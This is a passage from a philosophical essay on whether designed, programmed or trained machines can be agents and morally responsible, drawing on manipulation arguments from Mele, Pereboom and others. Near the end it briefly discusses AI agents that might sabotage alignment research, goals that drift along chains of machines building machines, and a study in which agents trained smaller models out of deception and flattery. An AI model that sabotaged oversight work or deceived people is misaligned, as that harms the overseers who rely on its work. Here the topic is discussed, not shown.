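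Putnam reports another version of Ziff's argument about life, which Ziff made in conversation. If something in a garden looks and grows like a flower but turns out to be full of gears, people call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. On this view, structure decides what is alive. Putnam replies that plants hardly do anything, so we have little except structure to judge them by. He then imagines two androids with the same psychology and the same amount of programming, one made of soft material like living tissue and the other of hardware. He finds it dogmatic to insist that the soft one is alive and conscious and the hard one is neither.

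He ends by saying that whether Oscar is conscious calls for a decision, not a discovery. People have to decide whether to treat robots as members of their linguistic community, and he would prefer to include them. That decision can't settle whether a robot is a minimal agent, because a dog can dig for a bone without being a member of anyone's linguistic community.

*Why Life is Necessary for Mind* gives a reason to think that a robot's agency belongs to other people. When a trapped fly struggles, we see the fly itself as the source of the effort, because flies have needs that develop as they live. When a welding robot keeps missing a misplaced joint, any frustrated intentions belong to the people who run the production line. The paper accepts that an animal owes its abilities to eons of evolution, but argues that the animal uses those abilities to satisfy its own wants.

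The contrast between a fly and a welding robot is convincing, but the paper explains it by the robot's lack of needs, and the robot would lack needs even if it had come together by chance. To attribute the difference to design, one would have to show that people can't build something that has needs, and the fact that evolution was mindless doesn't show that.

### Does belief in a creator rule out human agency?

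Many people believe that humans have a designer. In the Book of Genesis, God forms Adam from dust and then holds him responsible for eating the forbidden fruit. Adam is an artifact in this story, but the story makes little sense unless he is also an agent. If God was merely acting through Adam when he ate the fruit, then God punished him for something God did.

Someone who believes in such a creator and accepts that whatever is designed and programmed has only derived agency therefore seems committed to saying that human agency is derived too. They could reply that God designed people without programming them, but this works only if "programming" is meant strictly, and in that sense evolved programs have no programmer either. If the sceptic counts guided evolution as programming too, the many believers who think God guided human evolution would have to attribute human acts to God.

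Another answer is that God can give creatures agency of their own and engineers can't. That may be true, but it implies that an agent can have an intelligent maker, so the difference between God and engineers is one of skill or power. In his 1950 discussion of theological objections to thinking machines, Turing suggested that building such machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than having children does.

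Theologians have long disagreed about how a creator's agency relates to a creature's. Thomas Aquinas held that God gives creatures real causal powers, so that the same effect can come wholly from God and wholly from the creature. Nicolas Malebranche, a seventeenth-century French priest and philosopher, held that God is the only true cause, though even he tried to leave people some freedom to give or withhold consent. Belief in a creator is therefore compatible with several views of human agency, and a believer has to deny that people are agents only if she also accepts the sceptic's premise about design.

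An atheist doesn't escape the problem entirely, because the premise is that design necessarily makes agency derived. Anyone who thinks a creator could have designed real agents, and guided their development as closely as people guide a machine's, has to reject that premise, even if she is certain no creator exists.

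## Is a designed agent like a manipulated person?

Even if engineers can make a robot that is a real agent, it may be unfair to blame the robot for acting on values they chose, as it would be unfair to blame a woman for values that somebody had secretly implanted in her. *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä 2016) defends this comparison. Hakli and Mäkelä note that robots qualify as agents on several philosophical accounts, and they accept that robots can pursue goals, make decisions and plan, but they think robots lack autonomy. Philosophers use this word to mean self-government, which includes some control over one's own values and desires, whereas engineers call a vehicle autonomous if it can operate without a human controller. Hakli and Mäkelä hold that nobody can be morally responsible without autonomy in the philosophical sense.

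Most arguments against robot responsibility name a capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer punishment. Roboticists can reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this reply by granting every such capacity. Their imagined robot is conscious, has emotions, reflects critically on its values and keeps those it thinks are best supported by reasons. They argue that it may still not be responsible, because responsibility also depends on how the robot came to be this way.

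### Ann and Beth

They take this idea from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds a historical view of autonomy. On his view, whether people govern themselves depends partly on how they got their values. In his 1995 example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of reflection. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When he can't persuade her, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them.

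Neither woman knows about this. Beth now works as hard as Ann and loves it, and on reflection she fully approves of her new way of life, as Ann does of hers. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since the two are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, he concludes that their histories must explain the difference.

Suppose Beth then writes an article on Kant. She chooses the topic, spots a hole in her second draft and works out how to fix it. The dean didn't write the article, and he may never have read Kant. Beth clearly did the work, though one might hesitate to praise her for being so industrious. If Mele is right, the dean took away her autonomy but left her agency intact.

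Hakli and Mäkelä think that programming a robot is more like what the brainwashers did than like the way people normally acquire their characters. They answer the objection that genes and upbringing shape people too by arguing that outside influences can determine a person's character without undermining autonomy, depending on the kind of influence. In a later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they add that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible as members of a team with humans either.

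The comparison with Beth has an obvious weakness because the brainwashers destroyed values she already had, and a new robot has none to destroy. Hakli and Mäkelä answer with another of Mele's examples, in which a devil creates an agent whose values are in place from the start. The devil overrides no earlier values, but Mele still thinks it reasonable to say that the agent's values are compelled if the agent cannot get rid of them.

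### Values that a robot cannot shed

Mele calls a value practically unsheddable if a person's psychology prevents her from voluntarily creating conditions in which she could give it up or greatly weaken it. Someone with such a value is under a kind of compulsion, and unless she arranged this herself, the value isn't authentically hers. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to make her hate cigarettes for good is an exception, because she chose to have this disgust, even if she can never shed it.

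Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots that learn as well as to those that follow fixed rules. They argue that a robot needs some objective before it will do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning, the objective is the reward function, which they treat as a value that engineers implant. The robot can change its behaviour in ways nobody predicted, but it cannot remove the reward function that guides the changes. They conclude that the robot is not fully responsible for actions that stem from the reward function.

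Hakli and Mäkelä contrast such a robot with the son of a tyrannical soldier, who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of bloodshed he grows uneasy, questions what he is fighting for, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether anyone could imagine this story about a robot.

One difficulty is that a robot need not value what its reward function rewards, as the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin illustrates. Once training is over, there may be no reward signal left for the robot to care about. Hakli and Mäkelä could repair the argument by saying that the robot is stuck with whatever it learned to pursue, but then the value it cannot shed may be one that no engineer chose.

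A more serious difficulty is that people have unsheddable values too. Nobody can simply stop minding pain or wanting comfort, and nobody arranged to have these attitudes. If a man cheats on his taxes to pay for a softer bed, his crime stems partly from a desire for comfort that he couldn't shed, yet few people would excuse him. Even the mercenary probably didn't shed all his values. His unease at killing led him to reject the others, and he may have been unable to shed that unease.

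So an agent is not excused merely because its actions stem from something it could not change. How much a fixed value determines what the agent does seems to matter more. A robot that cannot stop being curious could still become a botanist or a burglar, and could have reasons for its choice, whereas a robot that cannot stop wanting to kill strangers has far less room to govern itself.

Hakli and Mäkelä also say that their argument doesn't require that an intentional agent did the programming, because on Mele's account anything can be the source of a compulsion. This makes their view more consistent, but it also means that the robot lacks autonomy because its values are unsheddable, not because someone designed it. If R2D3's accidental duplicate from the scrapyard had unsheddable values, it would be no more autonomous than the robot that Ted built.

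### Design as covert control

The computer scientist Simon Courtenage reached a similar conclusion in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2023 by comparing machines with companies. Many philosophers think that a suitably organised company can be morally responsible. Such a company has goals from its founders, procedures for choosing between options, and policies that define what counts as harm. A machine can have equivalents of all three. But Courtenage argues that responsibility also requires control over one's own choices, which a machine lacks because of how design works.

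Courtenage draws on Robert Kane's notion of covert nonconstraining control, in which someone manipulates another person's beliefs and desires so that she willingly does what he wants. Suppose a man wants his neighbour to suffer, and secretly blocks every option that would let a third person, Yusuf, spare her. If Yusuf spreads lies about the neighbour, he may still be to blame, because he may have wanted to do that anyway. But if the man has altered Yusuf's mind so that Yusuf cannot conceive of leaving her alone, Yusuf isn't to blame. Courtenage thinks designers control machines in this second way. They want to be sure that a machine will serve their goal, so they decide what it will want as well as what it can do. Companies avoid this problem because they consist of people, who have wills of their own and can change the company's aims.

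Designers often lack the assurance that Courtenage describes, as many experiments with trained systems have shown. But a failure of control doesn't by itself make the machine autonomous. If the dean's brainwashers had made a mistake and left Beth obsessed with chess, she would have an aim that nobody intended, but she would be no more self-governing than if the plan had worked. A machine's divergence from its makers' aims can be evidence that it has an aim of its own, in the sense that minimal agency requires, without being evidence of autonomy.

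Courtenage argues that even a machine that can rewrite its own code would judge each change by standards that came from its original design, so it could never escape the original manipulation. But people can't escape their starting points either. When the mercenary reconsidered his life, he had to use standards he already had, and he got the earliest of these from his genes and his father. If that didn't stop him from becoming his own man, Courtenage needs another reason to think it would stop the machine from doing the equivalent.

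Courtenage concedes that a robot might have enough freedom to be responsible if its design were weak enough. For example, a designer might give it only a very general goal, such as making people happy, and leave it to find out how. He doesn't say how weak the design would have to be.

### The goddess and the embryo

Mele later invented a case much closer to design than Beth's. It takes place in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of the universe and all its laws, so she can work out which fertilised egg, or zygote, would grow into a person who will bring the event about. She assembles that zygote atom by atom in a woman named Mary. It grows into Ernie, who has excellent self-control. Thirty years later he thinks the matter over rationally,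 judges that a certain deed would be best, and does it, bringing about the event as Diana planned.

Many people feel that Ernie isn't responsible. But if he isn't, it is hard to see how anyone else in his universe could be, since the past determines their choices just as completely. This is an argument against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. A compatibilist has to find a relevant difference between Ernie and the others or accept that he is responsible.

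According to Gudmunsen, Mele expects compatibilists to accept that Ernie is responsible. This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, who rely on Mele and say their argument is in the spirit of compatibilism, because Ernie's maker had a far more exact plan than any engineer has had. The devil's creature seems worse off than Ernie because it cannot shed its values, whereas nothing in Ernie's story prevents him from revising his. On this reading, Mele's historical view counts against agents that cannot revise the values someone gave them, but not against agents merely because they were designed.

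Diana's plan makes people uneasy, but John Martin Fischer doubts that it affects Ernie's responsibility. Gudmunsen quotes his suggestion that Diana might have put together the same zygote by accident. Ernie would then have had the same childhood, weighed the same reasons and done the same deed. If the deed is a murder, Diana's intention makes her more to blame, just as Clyde would be more to blame if he had beaten Fido as part of a plan. But two people can both be fully to blame for a murder, so Diana's guilt wouldn't have to reduce Ernie's.

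Mele also describes a version in which Diana plans everything Ernie will ever do, and Gudmunsen thinks it matters how much she plans. If she cares about only one deed and leaves the rest of his character as nature would have made it, Ernie may fail to be responsible for that deed and still be a responsible person. Machine designers don't fit either version well, because they usually aim at a broad pattern of behaviour but foresee very few of the particular acts it will include.

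Ernie does the deed, whether or not he is responsible for it. He considers the options himself, and if someone had shown him that the deed was a mistake, he would have decided against it. Diana may have known that nobody would, but that doesn't mean she makes the decision for him.

### Professor Plum's four histories

Derk Pereboom's 2001 four-case argument puts several kinds of influence in a sequence. In every case Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He reasons selfishly often but not always, he can usually control his behaviour by moral reasons, and no irresistible desire drives him to kill. The cases differ in what made him selfish, and each has a rough counterpart in the making and use of machines.

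| Case | What makes Plum reason selfishly | Counterpart for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists directly control his brain as he deliberates | Operator |
| 2 | Neuroscientists program his brain at the beginning of his life | Designer |
| 3 | His household and community train him rigorously while he is too young to resist | Trainer |
| 4 | He has a normal upbringing in a universe where past events and natural laws determine everything | Nature |

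Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He argues that the second case isn't relevantly different, since it can't matter whether the scientists did their work a few seconds or forty years before the murder. He also finds no relevant difference between the second and third cases, or between the third and fourth. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible even when nobody has manipulated him, and that determinism therefore rules out moral responsibility.

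Pereboom's argument is about whether Plum deserves blame for killing someone, which makes little sense unless Plum acted. In at least the last three cases, Plum deliberates, makes up his mind and acts. The first case is less clear. If the scientists produce each of his thoughts, Plum resembles Wolf's android, and some critics have doubted that he is acting at all. Pereboom later rewrote the case so that the scientists only press a button just before Plum starts to reason, which makes him more selfish but leaves the reasoning to him.

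Someone who wants to use these cases against machine agency therefore needs a further argument. If the scientists' early programming made the murder their act and not Plum's, the same reasoning would make it his parents' act in the third case. In the fourth case it would be nobody's act, even though Plum planned the murder just as carefully and killed Ms White.

### Where could a principled line fall?

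One possible place to draw the line is between the operator and the designer. Harry Frankfurt held that people are responsible for an act if they identify with the desire that moves them, whatever caused that desire. Two addicts may take the same drug, but one hates his craving, while the other is glad of it and wouldn't give it up. For Frankfurt, only the second identifies with his desire. He wrote, in a passage that Gudmunsen quotes, that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". He made an exception for continuous manipulation, because a person whose every state results from a fresh intervention would be a puppet with no character of his own. But if the manipulator gave him a stable character and then left him to live with it, he could be morally free.

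Fischer makes the same distinction, although his theory is historical. He thinks people are responsible only if they act from their own way of responding to reasons. When the scientists interfere with the adult Plum, his selfish reasoning isn't his own. But if they program him at the beginning of his life, they give him the only way of reasoning he has ever had, and Fischer sees no reason why it shouldn't be his.

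Pereboom is right that the date of the intervention can't matter in itself, but an operator and a designer also differ in whether they decide how the agent responds to something new. If Ms White had burst into tears and apologised, a scientist at the controls would have had to decide whether that changed anything. If the programming had ended decades earlier, that decision would have been left to Plum, with whatever sympathy and selfishness he had. This difference bears on agency more directly than on blame, as it does for a robot that nobody is steering any longer.

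Matheson (2012), in *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility and Machines*, proposes a distinction between strong and weak programming. Bert has strong programming, which makes him reason selfishly whenever he is about to have an unselfish thought. Cathy has weak programming. Early in her life, her programmers gave her a brain like that of someone who later became selfish, and then did nothing more. Cathy might change if she met a kind friend who encouraged her to think of others, but Bert could not. Matheson argues that manipulation removes responsibility by overriding something in a person's character, and that weak programming overrides nothing because it supplies the person's initial character. He concludes that androids with weak programming could be responsible.

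This distinction is close to Mele's question of whether an agent can shed what it was given, and it explains why the mercenary seems to have made himself into a new man. It doesn't match the distinction between designers and trainers. A designer could give a robot starting values that it may later outgrow, and a strict enough childhood could fix someone's outlook for life.

Matheson suggests that people still feel Cathy isn't responsible because they imagine that the programming suppresses a soul underneath her character. Some people may well think this way, but it can't be the whole explanation. A person who has never believed in souls might still be troubled that somebody chose Cathy's character for his own purposes.

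Gudmunsen took that worry seriously in his 2023 thesis and distinguished a trainer's influence from nature's. He argued that an act isn't autonomous if its causal source is another agent's action, and he identified the source using a test devised by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. In his view, ordinary children can act autonomously because their parents are the source of only some of what they do. Evolved needs, chance and the children's own reasoning account for much of the rest. A child whom a cult has indoctrinated from birth may not be autonomous.

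This implies, strangely, that Beth would be autonomous if a storm had changed her. Gudmunsen accepts that implication, disagreeing with Mele, who had suggested that it would make no difference if Beth got her new values from an electrical field instead of from the dean's brainwashers. But after the storm, her new values would be just as foreign to the life she had built, and her old friends would be just as entitled to say that this wasn't the Beth they knew. The dean's involvement may give her grounds to sue, but it is much less clear that it makes her less self-governing.

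One can also refuse to draw any line between the cases. Pereboom excuses Plum in all four, but Michael McKenna pointed out that a compatibilist can start from the fourth case, where Plum is like anyone else in a deterministic universe. It is far from obvious that Plum lacks responsibility there. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, it isn't obvious that he lacks it in the first case either. McKenna calls this a hard-line reply, because it accepts that a manipulated agent can be responsible if he has all the right capacities. He admits that it is jarring to say this of someone like Beth. It is less jarring to say it of Ernie, who never had another character to lose, and a designed robot resembles Ernie more than Beth.

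### What each theory would demand of a designer

Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, argues that every mainstream theory of responsibility leaves room for responsible designed agents, though some theories constrain the designer more severely than others. His thesis seems less permissive, since it held that existing artificial systems all fail to qualify because their designers are the source of most of what they do. The two positions are compatible because the later claim is about what is possible.

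Frankfurt's theory depends the least on an agent's past. To satisfy it, a designer would have to build an agent that has desires about its own desires and acts on the desires it identifies with. This might be very difficult, but the theory allows the designer to choose every one of those desires.

Fischer's theory also requires the agent to respond to moral reasons through a process of its own. A designer could install that process at the beginning, but the agent wouldn't meet this requirement if she kept replacing its decisions with hers. This would restrict a company that wanted to correct its robots from day to day.

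On Mele's view, as Hakli and Mäkelä use it, the designer would also have to make the agent's values sheddable. The agent wouldn't have to abandon its values, but it would need to be able to do something about one it came to think was bad, if only by asking for help, as a gambler can ask a casino to ban him. A designer who gave her robot this ability couldn't guarantee that it would always stay loyal.

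The view in Gudmunsen's thesis is more demanding still, because the designer would have to avoid being the source of most of what her creation does. She could leave its desires to chance, but he doubts that random desires would make a coherent agent, so he turned to open-ended evolution. Even if she meant to build a free agent and gave it eyes so that it could see for itself, he would count that choice as another way of determining what it does.

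Incompatibilists who believe in free will instead require that earlier events not settle the agent's choices. A designer could easily add a source of randomness, but as Courtenage points out, the instruction to follow its output is also part of the design. She would need to build a machine whose choices were both undetermined and up to it. Philosophers haven't agreed on how human choices could meet this condition, so the problem is not specific to machines.

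Minimal agency requires none of these. For example, a dog that can't shed its love of chasing squirrels is still acting when it chases one.

### When training supplies the approval

Anthropic addressed part of this problem in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. It hopes that Claude's choices can be its own even though training shaped its character, and remarks that everyone's character comes from somewhere. At the least, it hopes that what Claude does and thinks can be a coherent, rational expression of who Claude is, and one that Claude endorses. This is close to Frankfurt's view because it depends on how Claude's values fit together and whether Claude stands behind them, and doesn't require Claude to have chosen them.

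The obvious objection is that Anthropic trains the endorsement too. The brainwashers made Beth love her work and also made her approve of loving it, so her approval isn't reassuring. If developers reward a model for honesty and train it on a document that praises honesty, it isn't surprising that the model says it is glad to be honest. If the document had praised flattery, the model might have said it was glad to flatter. Anthropic acknowledges that training shapes Claude's endorsement of the constitution, and says it therefore doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the company got things right.

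The objection is strongest against treating a model's endorsement of its values as evidence that they are good. If the model would have approved of almost any values its developers chose, its approval is very weak evidence. Its words may not even show that it approves, since a model can learn to produce a sentence without having the attitude the sentence expresses.

The objection less clearly succeeds against the view that endorsing a value is part of what makes it one's own. Parents who teach a girl to be honest also teach her to think well of honesty. If she grows up to tell the truth even when she loses a job for it, and is proud of it, few people would say that the honesty belongs to her parents. One reason is that she has met liars who prospered and heard arguments for white lies, and could have changed her mind about honesty, as the mercenary did about his values. Beth had no such chance,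 because the brainwashers made sure that nothing was left in her to oppose her approval of her new values.

Researchers could look for a similar difference in models by training one on a document that contains a cruel or foolish rule among many sensible ones and praises them all equally. If the model later defended the bad rule as warmly as the others, its endorsement would probably be just a trained reflex. If it objected to the rule and gave reasons based on its other values, it would be evaluating what it had been taught. Those values would also have come from training, but a person who criticises one part of her upbringing has to rely on other parts of it too.

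Mele's condition would be harder to meet. Anthropic invites Claude to question the constitution and says it wants to know where Claude disagrees, but it also asks Claude not to change its own training without permission. In an ordinary deployment, a conversation doesn't alter a model's weights. A user might persuade a model that one of its values is mistaken, but the model would start its next conversation with the same value. If the developer took the objection seriously and retrained the model, the model would have helped to shed the value, much as an alcoholic helps to end an addiction by checking into a clinic. But the model depends on its developer to do this, while an alcoholic can usually try another clinic if one refuses.

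A model that failed all these tests might have no autonomy and deserve no blame, but it could still be acting. An addict who hates his craving doesn't endorse what he is doing either, yet he is the one who finds a dealer, bargains over the price and avoids his sister on the way home.

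## Does agency stay derived when machines build machines?

People made all the machines discussed so far, even if some of those people supplied little more than a score and a set of conditions. Machines now do part of this work. A program can choose the rewards that train another program, and a language model can write the examples that train its successor. Berkich argues that a machine designed by a machine still has only derived agency, two or more steps removed from its source. If Ted's robot guard designed another guard, the new guard's agency would be Ted's.

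On Berkich's view, the first guard has no purposes of its own to pass on, so the new guard must get its agency from Ted through the first. This reply depends on the unstated premise that derivation is transitive, meaning that if C derives its agency from B, and B derives its agency from A, then C derives its agency from A. Some relations, such as "older than", are transitive, but "parent of" isn't, since a parent's parent is a grandparent. "Derived from" could mean at least three things here, and they don't all pass down a chain in the same way.

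### Ancestry, authority and tracking

Calling a machine's agency "derived" could simply mean that the machine has causal ancestors. Ted built the first guard, which built another, and if the guards go on building guards, Ted will be an ancestor of the thousandth as much as of the first. But everyone has causal ancestors, and that doesn't make a descendant's acts the ancestor's. Leonardo's ancestors include microbes, for example, but we don't credit them with painting the *Mona Lisa*.

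Even this kind of transitivity is open to dispute when the question is what caused a particular act rather than what caused a thing to exist. In a well-known philosophical example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to survive, but it sounds wrong to say the boulder caused him to survive.

Derivation could also mean delegated authority. A woman who authorises an estate agent to sell her house is usually bound by the sale he arranges. If he hands the job to his brother without her permission, and the brother signs a contract, she usually isn't bound, because an agent in law normally needs the client's consent to appoint a substitute. A company might likewise authorise an AI agent to order stationery, and that agent might start another that leases a printer. Whether the second agent had the company's authority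 to do so depends on what the company allowed. So authority passes down a chain only if someone authorised each link. But authority determines who is bound by an act, which is different from who performed it, since the brother signed the contract whether or not the owner approved.

The sceptic needs something closer to tracking. A machine's aim tracks its designer's if a different aim in the designer would have led to a different aim in the machine. If Ted had loved company, he would have built a robot that opened the door to strangers, and that is a fairly good reason to call the robot's aim his.

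As a chain of machines building machines grows longer, its members can track the first designer's aim less reliably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each machine has a 0.9 probability of passing on its aim intact, independently of the others. The aim survives five links with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. After seven links the probability is about 0.48, so the aim is slightly more likely to have been lost than kept. After twenty it is about 0.12, even though the twentieth machine still certainly descends from the first designer.

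An aim can also survive along a chain of machines without depending on what the first designer wanted. If any robot that runs for long has to learn to keep its battery charged, whatever its makers want, the last robot in the chain may share the first designer's wish for a full battery. But it would have had that aim even if the designer hadn't.

In a real chain of machines, the original aims needn't fade at a steady rate. A monk who copies a manuscript from the original doesn't repeat the slips of the monks before him, and people could likewise test every machine against what they wanted at the start. But the machines might also share a weakness that makes them all miss the same mistake. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each AI agent helps human researchers align the next one, meaning make it do what people want.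 They set aside cases where an agent sabotages the work, or where the work fails and everyone knows it. They worry that because alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise, it could contain systematic errors that neither the people nor the agents notice. People would then be confident that the next agent had the right aims when it didn't.

When tracking fades, the first designer loses a claim to the last machine's aims, but the machine doesn't gain aims of its own as a result. In the party game where children whisper a sentence from ear to ear, "the bus leaves at nine" may become "the boss believes in wine", which is neither what the first child said nor what the last child thinks. The behavior of a machine at the end of a long chain could likewise be only the result of a garbled instruction. Whether the machine is pursuing anything would again depend on whether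 it changes its methods when they stop working.

When machines build machines, the later ones may also have features that didn't come from the original designer. In one version of Berkich's toy car, the notched disk makes further disks, which may incorporate information about obstacles and pathways. The position of the furniture would then partly determine the notches on the later disks.

### Finding the source of an act

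Tracking comes in degrees, so it would help to be able to compare a distant designer's influence with the machine's own. The test that Gudmunsen borrowed from the philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias might make this possible. They proposed it in 2017 to defend compatibilism.

The test relies on interventionism, a family of theories about causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, these theories start from the idea that manipulating a cause in the right way should change its effect. An act has many causes in this sense, and Deery and Nahmias say its source is the one with the strongest, or most invariant, relation to it.

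Tierney and Glick's *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* distinguishes two aspects of the strength of a causal relation. A relation is reliable if, with the circumstances held fixed, one can vary the cause over a wide range and still predict the effect. It is stable if it continues to hold when the circumstances change. Deery and Nahmias require a source to rank highest on both, though their argument depends mostly on stability.

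Deery and Nahmias apply the test to a man called Danny, who finds a wallet containing $500, thinks it over and keeps the money. Manny lives exactly the same life and also keeps the money, but the goddess Diana assembled his zygote so that he would. If a police officer had suddenly appeared, either man might have decided to keep the money but not gone through with it. But Diana wanted Manny's theft to happen, and would have arranged things differently if an officer had been due to walk past. His theft therefore depends more stably on her decision than on his own. They conclude that Diana is the source of Manny's theft, whereas Danny is the source of his own.

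One can apply the test to three robots that each have to escape a maze. The first follows a fixed program in which a programmer wrote down every turn. If the programmer had chosen another exit, the robot would have gone there, and if someone moves a wall, the robot will drive into it. Nothing in the robot predicts its turns better than the programmer's decision does, because the robot only carries out that decision, so the programmer is a good candidate for the source.

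The next robot learned to leave mazes because a trainer rewarded it for reaching the exit. If someone blocks a corridor, it tries another. The trainer's choice of reward helps to predict that the robot will get out, but is little help in predicting which way it will turn at the blockage, which depends on what the robot has learned about the maze. So the trainer may be a strong candidate for the source of the robot's escape, but the robot may be a stronger candidate than the trainer for the source of the turn. The choice of reward can also be a poor predictor of the larger outcome. In CoinRun, once the coin was no longer at the end of the level, the agent's learned tendency to go right predicted its route better than its trainers' decision to reward the coin did.

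For the last robot, people told a program to produce good maze-runners, and the program chose the reward. More things could now prevent their decision from having the intended result. The program might reward speed, for example, and produce a robot that races round in circles. But if the people inspect every robot and rerun the program until they get one that leaves the maze, their decision would predict the outcome very well, perhaps better than the trainer's did in the shorter chain. How well the original aim predicts the outcome seems to depend less on the number of links in the chain than on whether anyone keeps checking the final robot.

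Tierney and Glick describe a case with the same structure. A mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday and does so. The boss's decision is more stably related to the death, because bad weather won't stop a paid assassin and the boss can hire another if she fails. The assassin's decision is more reliably related to it, because she settles the method, the day and much else. Deery and Nahmias give no rule for weighing stability against reliability.

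Tierney and Glick think that every way of adding one causes trouble. If a source must win on both counts, the murder has no source, and neither the boss nor the assassin is responsible. If winning on either is enough, Manny is a source of his theft after all, since his decision is as reliably related to it as Diana's. If stability alone counts, the verdicts can be bizarre. Suppose a distracted driver crashes at a pothole that would have led to a crash under a wider range of conditions than his distraction would. The pothole would then be the source, and the driver would not be responsible. Letting sources come in degrees gives more sensible answers, but Manny would then be as much a source of his theft as Danny is of his, which defeats the purpose of the test.

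These objections damage the test as an account of responsibility. It can still be useful for asking how much a specified outcome depends on a designer, but it doesn't determine who acts. Even if the boss is the only source of the murder, the assassin bought the poison, put it in the food and watched the victim eat. A machine could likewise act while someone further up the chain had the more stable relation to the result.

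### A search for rewards

In some experiments, one machine selected the rewards another learned from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked what rewards evolution would give an animal that learns. They distinguished fitness, which scores an agent's whole life, from reward, which the agent learns from during its life.

The simulated agents lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. One corner had food and another had water, and which corners these were varied from life to life. Eating relieved an agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger raised its fitness by one. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After each drink, it had a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again.

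The agents learned by Q-learning, the method behind DQN. A computer tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and looked for the one that led to the highest average fitness. It tried them all instead of breeding the better ones, so this was a search but not strictly evolution. The winner was:

| State of the agent | Reward |
|---|---|
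| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

Agents were hungry most of the time, so the top two rows mattered most. Those rows differ by 0.04, which is a small penalty for being thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone included such a penalty, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agents drank plenty but didn't eat enough.

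An agent rewarded only for food has to learn that drinking water will eventually let it eat, whereas a penalty for thirst gives it an immediate reason to drink. Singh and colleagues describe evolved rewards as turning distant pressures on fitness into immediate pressures on an animal's behavior.

A further experiment hid the food in boxes. The food escaped unless the agent ate it as soon as the box was half open. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made hunger slightly less bad when a box was half open. Agents with this reward opened boxes long before there was food in them, and were ready when the food arrived. Singh and colleagues compare this behavior to play and curiosity.

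Samuel could call the agent's interest in water a subsidiary intention, because the experimenters cared only about hunger and the search added thirst as a means. That describes the search fairly, but inside the agent, avoiding thirst is a basic reward, not something it learned to want for the sake of food. If the experimenters removed the food for good, an agent with the winning reward function would still get the most reward by drinking whenever it got thirsty, even though this would no longer serve their purpose.

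People still chose the measure of fitness, the grid and the learning method, and they put thirst on the list of things a reward could depend on. If they had scored drinking instead of eating, the search would have produced a different reward function, so the agent's rewards tracked their aim while the search was running. The search set the size of the penalty, and each agent learned where its own food and water were.

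Later work leaves more of this open. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated agents inherit a parent's reward function, with mutations, and must keep up their energy to reproduce. Too much food stopped evolution, while sparser food that occasionally moved led to smaller rewards for movement. Bailey's *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* tests a method for updating an agent's reward function as its surroundings change. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot is stuck with the reward function it was given. Bailey's method lets that function change, but somebody still had to write the method, and Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that the robot is stuck with that.

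### Learning rules, judges and automated researchers

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, people wrote the rule by which the agents learned. Researchers at Google DeepMind automated writing that rule too (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025, *Nature*). They replaced the usual equations with a neural network, called a meta-network, that determines how an agent is updated after each experience. The meta-network's settings are random at first, so its updates are useless. Many agents learn with it, each in its own environment. The system measures their performance, calculates which changes to the meta-network would have improved it, makes those changes and repeats the process.

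The agents also make some predictions whose meaning nobody specified. The team later found that some of these anticipated important events, such as large rewards. A learning rule discovered on 57 Atari games also worked well in environments not used to discover it, and a later version trained on more environments was stronger.

This weakens the objection that whoever writes a machine's reward rule and learning algorithm writes its basic desires, because nobody wrote this learning algorithm. But a sceptic can still point out that people made the games and decided what scored points in them. Oh and colleagues also chose the environments, the measure of performance and the form of the meta-network.

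The team made the whole process deterministic so that they could reproduce any run exactly, but unlike Diana, they had to run it to find out which rule would come out. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, argue more generally that perfect prediction may be impossible in our world even if it is deterministic. If they are right, no designer at the head of a long chain could guarantee distant results as Diana does, unless they stayed to watch.

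Language models can also supply the judgements that train other models. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in 2022, a model compares pairs of answers using principles that people wrote, and its preferences help produce the reward for further training. The trained model therefore learns the first model's interpretation of the principles, including any mistakes, and follows the writers' intentions only as far as that interpretation captures them.

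In a study from August 2026, models took over more of the trainer's job. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct smaller models' faults, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the model for about half an hour and got back a score. It could then read the others' results and try again.

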